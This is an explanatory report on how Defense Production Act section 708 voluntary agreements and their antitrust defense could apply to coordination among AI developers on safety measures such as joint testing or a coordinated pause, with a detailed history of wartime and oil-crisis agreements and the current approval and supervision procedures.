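# Defense Production Act voluntary agreements and antitrust protection for AI safety coordination

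## What the Act allows and why AI companies might want it

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct, finance and coordinate private industry for national defense. Section 708, its main coordination power, lets the federal government bring competing companies together, approve an agreement among them and supervise how they carry it out. Companies that follow the agreement gain a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Oil companies, shipping lines and medical suppliers have worked under such agreements. As of December 2026, there is no public record of one among AI developers, so any account of how section 708 would apply to AI is untested legal analysis.

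The provision matters to AI because several safety measures need more than one company. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists the main ones for frontier developers, which build the most capable models or ones close to them. These companies could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share methods for keeping models under control, pool computing power for safety tests and write common technical standards. They could also agree to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but it focused on models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

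Slowing down is the hardest measure for an AI company to take alone, because its customers can move to a faster rival. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. A company worried about its rivals could try to get them to promise to slow down too, but US antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors legally risky.

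### Agreements among competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." A violation requires an agreement, so a developer that decides by itself to delay a model for six months has not broken section 1. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products over an alleged deal to slow AI development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to each company slowing down on its own. They count the July statement, with its line about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," as an early step toward the deal.

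A violation also requires a restraint of trade. Because every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, courts read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their justification. If two AI companies agree that neither will sell a subscription for less than $20 a month, they are fixing prices, and a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement to show that they broke the law. The court will not consider evidence that $20 is a fair price or that the companies spend the extra money on safety research.

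Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Suppose the same two companies write a common test for whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and each stays free to decide what to release and what to charge. The plaintiff must first show real harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. If it does, the companies must show a benefit to competition, perhaps that buyers can now compare models on a measure they trust. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. The joint test would probably survive because it restricts competition so little.

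Safety does not obviously count among the "benefits to competition." In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, reasoning that Congress had already chosen competition and a defendant could not defend a restraint by saying that competition itself was harmful. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI safety. One said the 1978 ruling arguably bars courts and agencies from offsetting lost competition with safety benefits at all. Others thought the existing rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and most of the group wanted no special exemption.

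These experts disagree less than it seems, because the answer depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test hardly reduces competition, so there is little harm to offset. A coordinated pause is an agreement to stop or slow training or release under stated conditions. Its purpose is to restrain the companies, and safety is its only justification, so a court could well treat it as a plain restriction of output.

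### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act through civil suits and, for the worst conduct, criminal prosecutions, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, brings civil cases against "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their states' own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs can also sue if they are customers, suppliers or rivals who lost money because of the agreement.

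Private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages, or three times their actual loss, and the defendant also pays their legal fees. If a jury found that a slowdown had cost subscribers $100 million in value, the companies would owe $300 million plus fees. The high multiple makes private suits worth bringing, as Congress intended, so a friendly administration cannot eliminate the risk. Even if the Justice Department approves of a safety agreement in a letter, a state attorney general or a class of subscribers can still sue.

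A large part of section 708's appeal is the breadth of its antitrust defense. The defense applies to civil and criminal actions under the federal antitrust laws, including the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and under similar state laws. A company that meets the conditions can raise it against any of the plaintiffs just described.

### What else is in the Act

Harry Truman signed the DPA during the Korean War, and its drafters modeled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defense, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Three of the Act's titles remain in force.

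Title I lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before any others. The first Trump administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct General Motors, General Electric and others to make ventilators. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued a rule on priority orders for energy. Companies must accept such orders, with some exceptions, and willful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

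Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand the supply of goods the country needs for defense. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The money can also go to projects not directly related to combat, such as a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York that recently received funding, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

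Title VII contains the rest of the Act, including its definitions, a scheme for calling industry executives into government service, a power to demand information from companies, and section 708. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on this title to require AI developers to report on how they trained and tested their models. Mehra thinks this use went beyond the statute.

Most of the Act has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly moved. In August 2026 the date was September 30 of that year, and a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would add five years. Section 708 would stay in force even if those parts expired, because Congress left it out of the expiry clause.

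The more important difference is that Title I is compulsory and section 708 is voluntary. The President cannot use section 708 to order a company into an agreement, and a company that declines an invitation commits no offense. A company may still feel pressure to accept, because the government inviting it also holds the powers of Title I.

### The parts of a section 708 agreement

A voluntary agreement is an agreement among companies that the government initiates, approves and supervises under section 708. Developers can ask the government to start the process, but if they settle terms among themselves first and seek approval afterward, the antitrust defense does not cover their earlier conduct. A plan of action is a documented method that participants use to carry out an existing agreement. The sponsoring agency is the department whose Senate-confirmed official develops and administers the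 agreement on the President's behalf.

Suppose the Commerce Department sponsored a voluntary agreement under which frontier developers told one another when a model showed signs of helping with cyberattacks. The agreement would set out that purpose, who could join and what kinds of information they could exchange. A plan of action under it would specify which tests count, how quickly a developer must report a result and which employees at the other companies may read it. Commerce would run the meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC would monitor what the companies did.

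### A defense and an immunity

The subsection of the Act that creates the companies' antitrust protection makes it a defense, and whoever raises it has the burden of proof. Lawyers and journalists often call the protection "immunity," and another subsection refers to "antitrust immunity."

An immunity prevents a suit, or ends it before the company has to hand over documents. A 2015 federal law on sharing information about cyber threats comes close to this. Felstead explains that under the law, sharing by companies for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws." A defense applies only once a suit is under way. After the plaintiff files and the two sides exchange documents, the company must prove that its conduct fell within an approved agreement and met the statute's other conditions. This can take years. Even a company with a strong defense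 may settle to avoid a small chance of paying treble damages to every subscriber in the country.

Section 707 of the DPA protects anyone from damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with a rule or order under the Act, but this protection does not cover antitrust claims. Under the opening words of section 708, nothing in the Act gives anyone immunity or a defense under the antitrust laws, apart from the defense in section 708 itself. A government order to coordinate would therefore not by itself protect companies from antitrust claims.

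Section 708 offers AI companies less than they have asked for and involves the government more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations and said that it would not need to take part in them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Section 708, by contrast, requires the government to take part.

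In return, the companies would get broader protection than they have under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the main existing statute for joint research. That act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Section 708 has no such exclusion, and its defense does not depend on whether a court would otherwise apply the per se rule or the rule of reason. On its face, it could therefore cover both a shared test and a coordinated pause, if the government had approved them.

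It is harder to say whether coordination on AI safety could actually qualify under section 708. Congress wrote the section to address threats to national defense and to the programs that prepare for them, and it had factories, fuel and ships in mind. If AI safety coordination could qualify, it is also unclear how much of their independence from government the companies would have to give up in return.

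## Wartime pools, oil emergencies and the rewriting of the law, 1950 to 1975

Under the original 1950 version of section 708, the President could approve a voluntary agreement and ask companies to act under it. If he also found that the action contributed to the national defense, the antitrust laws did not apply to it. This gave companies much more protection than a legal defense would have, because a company that had done what the President asked did not have to prove anything about its motives or paperwork. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a power to grant blanket immunity. Bomber makers, banks and oil companies all used the immunity before Congress removed the power in 1975.

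The model for section 708 was a 1942 law under which the chairman of the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization, could protect companies from antitrust law by certifying that their joint action served the public interest. He had to consult the Attorney General, who could not block the certification. Government officials thought the system worked very well, according to Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a history of section 708 that the consulting firm wrote for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Small businesses were less happy because they believed the Second World War had concentrated contracts and economic power in the largest corporations.

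The Truman administration asked for a similar power in July 1950, weeks after North Korea invaded the South. Congress agreed but gave the Attorney General a veto. The official running an agreement also had to consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before asking companies to do anything.

The 1950 text did not specify how the Attorney General should weigh competition against defense. The Justice Department decided to review only whether an agreement restricted competition as little as possible, and not to question whether the country needed it. The Department also required full-time government employees to chair the committees, write the agendas and keep complete minutes, and it allowed only a government representative to make the final decision. Congress put many of these conditions into the statute in 1975.

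### Factories and banks in the Korean War

By October 8, 1951, the Attorney General had approved 24 agreements and was considering six more. Eleven covered Army "integration committees," whose members made the same weapon or part and helped one another with production. Another five covered pools of small businesses that hoped to win defense contracts together but mostly failed to. The total for the Korean War period reached 77 agreements. Excluding the small-business pools, the number active at one time peaked at 34 in 1952. Some committees were small, while others covered much of an industry. The one for heavy military trucks began with five members, and the one for artillery and mortar shells began with 82.

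The B-47 bomber committee shows how closely competitors could work together. Boeing had designed the plane, and the Air Force wanted Douglas and Lockheed to build it too. After the Attorney General approved the plan in June 1951, each company sent a representative to Wichita, Kansas, where the three worked full-time in adjoining offices under an Air Force colonel. They exchanged engineering changes and manufacturing methods, and their decisions bound all three companies once the government approved them. The Air Force said the committee had saved time "when time was the decisive factor" and had made parts from the three factories interchangeable from the start.

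Analytic Sciences doubted that all of this required an antitrust exemption. The Air Force could have saved much of the money on tools by having the three companies use the same subcontractors. The Attorney General had similar doubts when he reviewed the surviving committees in 1961. One group of companies that ran government plants for loading explosives into shells had saved about $1.5 million by standardizing its equipment lists. He called the group's defense value "more a matter of convenience than urgent necessity," but let it continue because its members barely competed with one another.

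The committee on small-arms ammunition worried him more, although it had saved an estimated $3.6 million on spare parts. The two corporate groups that dominated the commercial ammunition business both belonged to the committee. They used many of the same methods for military and sporting cartridges, so discussing one revealed a good deal about the other. A company that knows its rival's costs and capacity can often avoid a price war without a secret deal. Nobody had complained, but he warned that exchanging this information could stabilize their commercial business "even without overt understandings."

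An agreement among lenders, by contrast, was meant to get competitors to do less business. Military spending was pushing up prices in 1950, and the government wanted banks to stop financing speculation. The DPA allowed binding controls on consumer and real estate loans, but not on business loans. A bank that turned down a speculator on its own would lose him to another bank. Bankers therefore suggested a joint program, and in March 1951 the Federal Reserve invited the country's lenders to take part.

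A national committee of lenders, chaired by a Federal Reserve governor, published guidelines on which loans were proper. It considered loans for defense production and food processing proper, but not loans to buy out a company's shareholders or to speculate. Banks could take doubtful cases to one of 43 regional subcommittees, but nobody could force a bank to follow the advice.

Of all the Korean War agreements, this one came closest to a coordinated pause. New loans to metal manufacturers and utilities grew in 1951, while loans to retailers, wholesalers and commodity dealers fell, but the sponsors admitted that they could not separate the program's effects from those of higher taxes, price controls and full warehouses. Analytic Sciences concluded that the program probably did work, mainly because the participants thought nothing else would have worked.

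Members of Congress objected that home buyers faced binding rules while businesses faced only voluntary ones, and that bankers seemed to be policing themselves. The Federal Reserve suspended the program in May 1952, after 14 months. In June, Congress banned further agreements under section 708 to control credit.

### Iran, 1951

The oil agreements lasted much longer and caused more trouble. In April 1951, workers went on strike at the Abadan refinery in Iran, which could make 10 to 20 percent of the world's aviation fuel. The Interior Department proposed an agreement under which American oil companies would spread the remaining supplies across friendly countries. Iran then nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which owned the refinery, and a strike of several weeks turned into an indefinite loss of supply.

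The Attorney General approved the agreement on June 25, 1951. It created a Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee of company representatives. The Attorney General at first objected to having an oil executive as chairman but relented because of the emergency.

The companies reported their supplies to the Interior Department, which could then see where shortages were developing. The department asked the committee for a plan of action, and the first plan was approved on August 2. Under it, the companies raised production outside Iran, swapped supplies and shared transport. For example, they could send Middle Eastern crude to Europe instead of to American refineries if state regulators let American wells pump more to make up the difference. The companies moved 33 million barrels of oil into Europe under the plan.

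The Attorney General withdrew his approval of the plan in September 1952, after the Interior Department judged that the emergency had eased. The committee closed in January 1953, but the Defense Department had come to rely on its statistics and wanted the committee restored. The Justice Department accepted a new agreement with tighter terms, which took effect on July 20, 1953. The committee could meet only when the Interior Department called a meeting, with an official present and a government-approved agenda. It could not recommend joint action unless the Interior Secretary had found that an emergency existed.

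These terms still allowed competing oil companies to meet often in peacetime, although the arrangement was meant for emergencies. Between April 1954 and January 1955, their subcommittees on production, refining, distribution and statistics met about once a week to compare information and prepare figures for military planners.

### Congress narrows the exemption, 1955

By 1955 the fighting in Korea had ended. Congress had let four of the Act's seven titles lapse, including the powers to ration goods and to fix wages and prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the antitrust exemption should end too. The Cold War might last for decades, he said, and he did not want a wartime exception to become permanent. He said he could accept an extension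 if Congress limited it to military procurement.

Congress did roughly that. From August 1955, new agreements could cover only the exchange of technical information, production techniques and patents for equipment that the Defense Department was buying mainly for military use, and of the materials, machinery and staff needed to make it. Congress also told the Attorney General to review every existing agreement within 90 days and cancel any whose harm to competition outweighed its benefit to defense.

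One large exception allowed agreements approved before the amendment to continue if they passed the review, even if they had nothing to do with military equipment. The oil agreement continued under this exception.

The new limits still allowed manufacturers to share production experience, which was the help the Army most wanted. In 1961 the Army formed a committee for the M-14 rifle, whose first two commercial makers had begun badly. One had delivered only about 600 of the 5,000 rifles due in June 1960. The Army brought in a third company, TRW, which made jet engine parts and had never built a rifle. The committee passed on what the other two had learned, and TRW avoided their early mistakes. The Defense Department ended the program two years later.

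Few other new agreements followed. By 1970 only four were active and two were on standby. Analytic Sciences attributes the decline mainly to smaller military orders and a change in strategy, rather than to the 1955 law. Planners had begun to expect a short nuclear war, in which nobody would have time to organize factories.

### Suez, 1956

On July 26, 1956, Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal, Europe's main route for Middle Eastern oil. The heads of the Interior Department and the Office of Defense Mobilization proposed a Middle East Emergency Committee of American oil companies. The 1955 amendment ruled out a new agreement for this purpose because most of the oil was for civilians. Officials instead treated the committee as the executive arm of the existing oil agreement. Neither the Justice Department nor Congress seriously challenged this generous reading of the exception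 for existing agreements.

The committee was formed on August 10 with a plan of action for the loss of the canal. Members could pool tankers and storage regardless of who owned them, lend or sell one another oil, and change how much they produced and refined abroad. Four schedules set out details such as which regions would give up oil, which would receive it and how tankers would be rerouted. Subcommittees handled tankers, pipelines, production, refining, distribution, statistics and public information.

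To make this work, the companies had to exchange much the same sensitive information that companies would need to divide up markets. Suppose one company had crude oil in Venezuela and customers in Japan, while another had crude in the Persian Gulf and customers in France. With the canal closed, a tanker from the Gulf to France had to sail around Africa. If the two companies swapped cargoes, both voyages became shorter and the same tankers could carry more oil. To find such swaps, each company had to learn where its rivals' oil was, who was waiting for it and which ships were free.

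Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October. The fighting closed the Suez Canal, and the pipelines from Iraq shut down. By early December the French government had only about two months' worth of oil, according to TIME's *OIL* (1956). Attorney General Herbert Brownell had by then agreed to let 15 American companies pool their resources. He said the plan had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances," according to The Press' *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (1956). He accepted them because the free world did not otherwise have enough tankers to supply Western Europe.

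The government decided when the plan would start, so an ally that needed the oil had good reason to listen to Washington. The companies were ready before the government was willing to proceed. The Press reported in mid-November that Washington would probably go ahead once a United Nations force had stabilized the region. The State Department's published record of the crisis covers the start of the plan in the same chapter as the British and French decision to withdraw their troops.

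The Attorney General approved an amended plan on December 3, 1956. Once the plan began, the American committee worked with a series of industry committees in Europe. The official in charge of the oil agreement also had to approve the committee's dealings with each European group, which brought those dealings under the antitrust exemption. Finlay recalled these details for the Interior Department in 1967, on behalf of Standard Oil of New Jersey, in *Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department*.

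Between November 1956 and March 1957, the affected countries received an average of about 3 million barrels a day, more than 90 percent of Europe's normal needs. The committee was responsible for only part of this, since the total presumably includes oil that would have reached Europe anyway. Analytic Sciences also reports that the companies moved about 52 million barrels under the emergency arrangements. That was only about 17 days of supply at the average rate, but it would have been hard to do without in the middle of winter.

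### Prices, hearings and a prosecution

Fuel prices rose during the crisis, and members of Congress received many complaints. Senators Estes Kefauver and Joseph O'Mahoney opened investigations. *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (U.S. Senate, 1957), the record of joint committee hearings, includes documents on the emergency committee, oil prices and a federal civil suit against oil companies. Analytic Sciences cites the historian Klebanoff, who concluded that the price rises had seriously weakened European economies by draining away money for investment.

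The Justice Department prosecuted 29 oil companies on charges of conspiring to raise prices after the Suez Canal closed. A federal judge acquitted all of them in 1960. The verdict meant that prosecutors had failed to prove an agreement on price, but it did not settle whether knowing one another's supplies had made it easier for each company to raise prices by itself, which would not have been a crime.

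The suspicion lasted for decades. In 1985, plaintiffs in a group of Los Angeles lawsuits still alleged that oil companies had fixed prices on the West Coast for years and had contrived the shortage of 1973 and 1974. They traced some of the alleged collusion to the section 708 agreement. These allegations were not findings, but they show why a company might hesitate to join even a government-approved agreement.

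Oil companies nevertheless wanted to use the same route when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors in June 1967. Finlay wrote that his company's lawyers saw no other way, short of a new law, for American companies to work together effectively in the crisis. The government declared an emergency and the companies drew up another plan. By October supplies looked adequate, so they put it on standby.

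### An accident in 1969 and a rewrite in 1975

Congress removed the 1955 limits in 1969, for reasons that had little to do with defense. With inflation rising again, the House Banking Committee wanted binding controls on credit, while its Senate counterpart preferred a voluntary program like the one of 1951. To allow a voluntary program, Congress repealed both the 1952 ban on credit agreements and the rule limiting new agreements to military equipment. The repeal also removed the Attorney General's duty to weigh each agreement's harm against its benefits, which Analytic Sciences calls inadvertent.

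The change may not have achieved its purpose, because agreements still had to further the objectives of the DPA, which did not include fighting ordinary inflation. The agencies that sponsored agreements seem to have barely noticed that their powers had grown.

Congress's next rewrite of the law was deliberate. After Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, prices soared, and many Americans suspected that the oil companies had profited from the shortage or even arranged it. Meanwhile, companies were preparing to share oil under a new international program, using section 708 for antitrust protection. Senator William Proxmire, chairman of the Banking Committee, proposed much stricter rules for every voluntary agreement.

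His first draft would have allowed an agreement only when an "imminent or probable danger" faced the country, and only to secure production in case of attack. Leslie Bray, who ran the Federal Preparedness Agency, told the committee that this left too little time to prepare. He also objected that the draft put the Attorney General in charge of judging defense needs and did not adequately protect classified information. Congress feared abuses, but Bray said he knew of no serious misuse of section 708. Only one of the eight existing agreements was then in active use.

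Proxmire accepted Bray's main points. The final law required a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or preparedness, and it left the sponsoring agency to judge defense needs. It kept most of the new procedures. The Attorney General had to approve an agreement twice, once before the companies began drafting it and again before it took effect. The second approval required a necessity finding, a written finding that the purpose could not be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or with no agreement at all. Every agreement expired after two years unless officials renewed it.

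Congress also opened the process to outsiders. The sponsoring agency had to announce drafting meetings a week in advance and send a verbatim transcript to the Justice Department and the FTC. The public could attend unless the agency closed a meeting to protect classified information or other information shielded by law. Companies had to keep records of how they carried out the agreement and let the government copy them. A federal employee had to attend every meeting, and the Attorney General and the FTC monitored the agreement for harm to competition. Anyone who thought the government had wrongly withheld a transcript could sue for it.

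Congress replaced the exemption with a defense. To use it, a company had to show that it had acted in good faith, fully complied with the statute and its rules, and kept to the terms of the agreement. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the new section 708 was enacted on December 16, 1975, and took effect 120 days later. Amendments in 1991 and 2009 changed some of the section's terms.

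### A separate law for oil sharing

The United States and 18 other countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to prepare for another embargo. According to a Justice Department memo, its International Energy Program required members to keep emergency reserves, restrain demand, share oil and exchange information. Sharing oil required companies to coordinate, because they owned most of the tankers and knew where the cargoes were. A voluntary agreement for this purpose, under section 708, began operating in March 1975.

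The oil agreement was a poor fit for section 708. Congress wanted close control over the oil companies, while military planners wanted to organize arms production quickly and sometimes in secret. Bray thought agreements like it "perhaps belong in other laws," because officials had time to debate them in public before the next emergency.

Congress was already working on such a law, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, but could not be sure it would pass. As a fallback, it added a new section 708A to the DPA with special rules for the international program. According to a White House memo in the Ford Library, these rules would not apply if the energy bill became law. The bill became law on December 22, 1975, six days after the DPA amendments, making section 708A redundant. Congress did not repeal the section until 1991.

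The provision for international oil sharing now sits outside the DPA, at 42 U.S.C. 6272, *International voluntary agreements*. It sets the only procedures for agreements that carry out the program's emergency measures, and for antitrust protection under them. The White House memo warned that the energy law would prevent any new international oil agreement outside the program, however useful. The government let the Interior Department's old agreement on foreign oil lapse on July 1, 1976, rather than rebuild it under the stricter rules.

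### Could the oil have moved without the agreements?

Critics argued that the oil agreements helped the largest companies keep their markets. When Iran's oil was cut off in 1951, smaller companies might have won customers by finding other supplies, but the agreement let the major companies fill the gap together. Roy Prewitt of the FTC said that it allowed them to "protect the markets formerly supplied by Anglo-Iranian" from independents and other outsiders. Even if every company had followed the rules, the agreement would have protected the established companies, because it kept existing customers supplied through existing channels.

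The industry also helped decide how far the government would supervise it. In 1948 the Interior Secretary asked the National Petroleum Council, an industry advisory body, to draft a national oil policy. The Council also sent him a report on emergencies that recommended as little government control as possible. Klebanoff thought the Council's work set the limits for the later oil committees. Similarly, the bankers who proposed the credit program went on to write its guidelines.

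Defenders could reply that somebody had to match cargoes with ships, and only the companies knew enough to do it quickly. The government could have seized tankers or ordered deliveries, but it would still have had to ask the companies where the oil was. Brownell's decision is good evidence for this view. He disliked the plan and had good reason as Attorney General to look for a less restrictive one, but he approved it because of the tanker shortage. This defense is weaker for the weekly statistical meetings of 1954, when no emergency required rivals to meet. The companies could have sent their figures separately to the Interior Department, which could have added them up.

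Speed is the difficult part of the defenders' case. The Suez plan was ready when the canal closed because an oil agreement already existed and the companies had been preparing since August. After the 1975 rewrite, Analytic Sciences estimated that setting up an agreement from scratch would take at least several weeks, and longer if the Attorney General wanted detailed justification. It advised agencies that expected to need an agreement in an emergency to negotiate it beforehand and keep it on standby.

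## The rules in force: how an agreement is made, supervised and used in court

Section 708, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4558, is the 1975 text with substantial amendments from 1991 and 2009. Most of it is procedure, which is easier to follow with an example. Suppose the Energy Department fears an attack on the power grid and wants the companies that make large transformers to share spare parts and divide up urgent orders. These companies compete for the same customers, so an agreement about who builds what for whom would normally carry a serious antitrust risk.

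### From a finding to an invitation

Under the U.S. Code, the President must first find that a situation "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it. This is a low bar, because the threat only has to be possible and the President does not have to declare an emergency, hold a hearing or publish evidence. President Trump used the statute's exact words in a memorandum to his Defense Secretary on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

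The President can then consult companies himself or delegate the job, but only to someone the Senate has confirmed, which excludes most White House advisers. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, contains the standing delegation. In March 2020 President Trump added a separate delegation for the pandemic to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security.

The Energy Secretary would have to consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before contacting a transformer maker, and would need the Attorney General's approval to start talking to any company. The Attorney General makes the decisions and must consult the FTC repeatedly, but the FTC has no veto at this or any later stage.

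The Secretary could invite utilities and the electricians' union as well as the manufacturers, because the statute also mentions finance, agriculture, labor and "other interests." A general law on advisory committees normally makes agencies hold open meetings when they take advice from a group of outsiders, but it does not apply to these consultations. Congress extended the exemption to them in 2009. Before that, it covered only work under an agreement that the government had already approved.

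### Writing the agreement

An agency must have rules for developing and carrying out voluntary agreements before it can sponsor one. The Attorney General must approve the rules. The agency must publish the proposed rules, then publish the final rules at least 30 days before they take effect. An agency that already has rules can start drafting an agreement right away.

Meetings to draft an agreement must still have the week's notice, public access and verbatim transcript that Congress required in 1975. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone interested can send written comments. The sponsoring official or a delegate chairs every meeting, and the Attorney General and the FTC chairman attend or send someone. Once the companies agree on a text, the chair sends it to the Justice Department, the FTC and Congress.

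Closing a meeting to the public has become easier since 1975. In 1991 Congress replaced the two original grounds with the longer list in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. That list includes trade secrets and confidential business information. The transformer makers would need to discuss their costs, order books and spare capacity, and the agency could now close the meeting for that reason alone. This is a little awkward, because outsiders are least likely to hear the conversations in which companies can do the most harm to competition.

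The transcript partly makes up for this. The public can inspect both the transcript and the agreement, and the government can withhold only classified information, information that another law protects, and confidential business information. These are three of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records. Section 708 does not include the exemption for internal deliberations, so officials cannot withhold a transcript merely because it reveals their deliberations.

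Lawsuits over withheld records or closed meetings go to the federal district court in Washington. The judge decides the question afresh and may read the disputed documents in private. The government has the burden of justifying the secrecy.

### Two approvals and a five-year limit

Two officials must approve the finished text. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for the national defense purpose that started the process. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, then decides whether to make the necessity finding, which requires that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" in a less anticompetitive way.

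The Attorney General might ask whether the Energy Department could collect the transformer makers' inventory lists itself and publish a combined list of spare parts. If that would be enough, he should refuse to let competitors divide up orders. If utilities would still wait two years because every factory was building the same popular unit, he could let them do so. The word "reasonably" gives him some discretion, so he does not have to show that every alternative is impossible.

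The Attorney General must publish the finding in the Federal Register. Congress receives a copy of the agreement but cannot veto it, and the statute sets no waiting period for Congress to read it.

A plan of action needs its own certification and its own necessity finding, which limits how much the companies gain from a broad agreement. The transformer makers might win approval for an agreement that allows them to "coordinate production in an emergency," but they could not safely divide up orders under a later plan until both officials had approved that plan too. An agency can prepare by getting the general agreement approved before an emergency and leaving the details for later.

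Agreements and plans expire after five years unless both officials repeat and publish their certification and finding immediately before the expiry date. The limit was two years until 2009.

If the agency already has its rules, the fixed waiting periods total only 17 days, ten before the first contact with companies and seven before the first drafting meeting. The rest of the time depends on how quickly competitors can agree on a text and how many questions the Attorney General asks.

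### When infrastructure has already failed

Congress added a faster route in 2009 for events that degrade or destroy critical infrastructure. Suppose hackers wreck a dozen transformers and cut power to part of the country. The President must personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs. The Energy Secretary can then approach transformer manufacturers without consulting the Attorney General and the FTC ten days beforehand, and the President publishes the required rule and meeting notice "as soon as is practicable."

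The exception saves less time than it seems to. It removes the ten-day consultation but does not mention the certification, the necessity finding, or the Attorney General's approval of the approach to companies, which is a separate requirement in the next clause of the statute. The Attorney General can therefore still stop an emergency agreement. It is also unclear whether the usual 30-day wait applies to the rule that the President publishes, because the exception refers back to the provision containing that wait. An agency would presumably argue that "as soon as is practicable" replaces the wait, and a plaintiff could argue that it only changes when the wait begins.

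The trigger is narrow too. The defense needs must result from "an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure," so the damage has to come first. If the Energy Department knew only that hackers were planning an attack, it would have to use the ordinary procedure.

### Supervision after approval

Once an agreement takes effect, a federal employee other than a temporary consultant must attend every meeting the companies hold to carry it out. The sponsoring official, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman must receive notice and may attend or send someone. The sponsor must also notify Congress in writing beforehand. These meetings are open to the public on the same terms as drafting meetings, and if the agency closes one, it can publish the notice up to ten days afterward.

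Section 708 does not define "meeting." If an engineer at one transformer maker phones an engineer at another about a late shipment of insulators, the call might count as a meeting to carry out the agreement, with no official on the line. The agency's rules or the plan of action can settle such questions in advance, and careful company lawyers would insist that they do.

Participants must promise in writing to let the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC inspect and copy their records of the agreement. The public can see whatever the government obtains this way, subject to the same three exemptions as the drafting transcripts. A company therefore has to assume that a competitor, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer may read anything in those records that is not a business secret.

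The Attorney General and the FTC chairman must check that participants keep to the terms of each agreement and that it still serves its purpose, and guard against "anticompetitive practices and effects." Both agencies must also study whether agreements injure small businesses or concentrate economic power. The Attorney General reports the results to Congress and the President at least once a year. The sponsoring official sends a separate annual report on what each agreement has contributed to national defense.

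Congress also tried to prevent a few large companies from running an agreement for themselves, the old complaint about the oil committees. Participants must be "reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment of such industry." The Energy Department, for example, could not let the three biggest transformer makers keep everyone else out. But the wording gives no individual company a right to join, and the word "segment" lets the agency decide which part of the industry to include. It might include only makers of the highest-voltage units, if only they mattered for the emergency.

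Either the Attorney General or the sponsoring official can terminate or modify an agreement in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman. They need no reason and do not have to give the companies notice. The antitrust protection stops immediately for anything the companies do afterward, but remains for what they did before. A transformer maker that had handed a rival its orders for the next year would have to stop cooperating that day, and might find it hard to get the customers back.

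### Proving the defense

Suppose the agreement has run for two years when a utility sues, alleging that the manufacturers used the emergency to divide up customers and that its transformer bills doubled. The manufacturers invoke the antitrust defense in subsection (j) and must prove every element of it. They would have the same burden in a criminal case, although the Justice Department would then be prosecuting conduct that another part of the government had approved.

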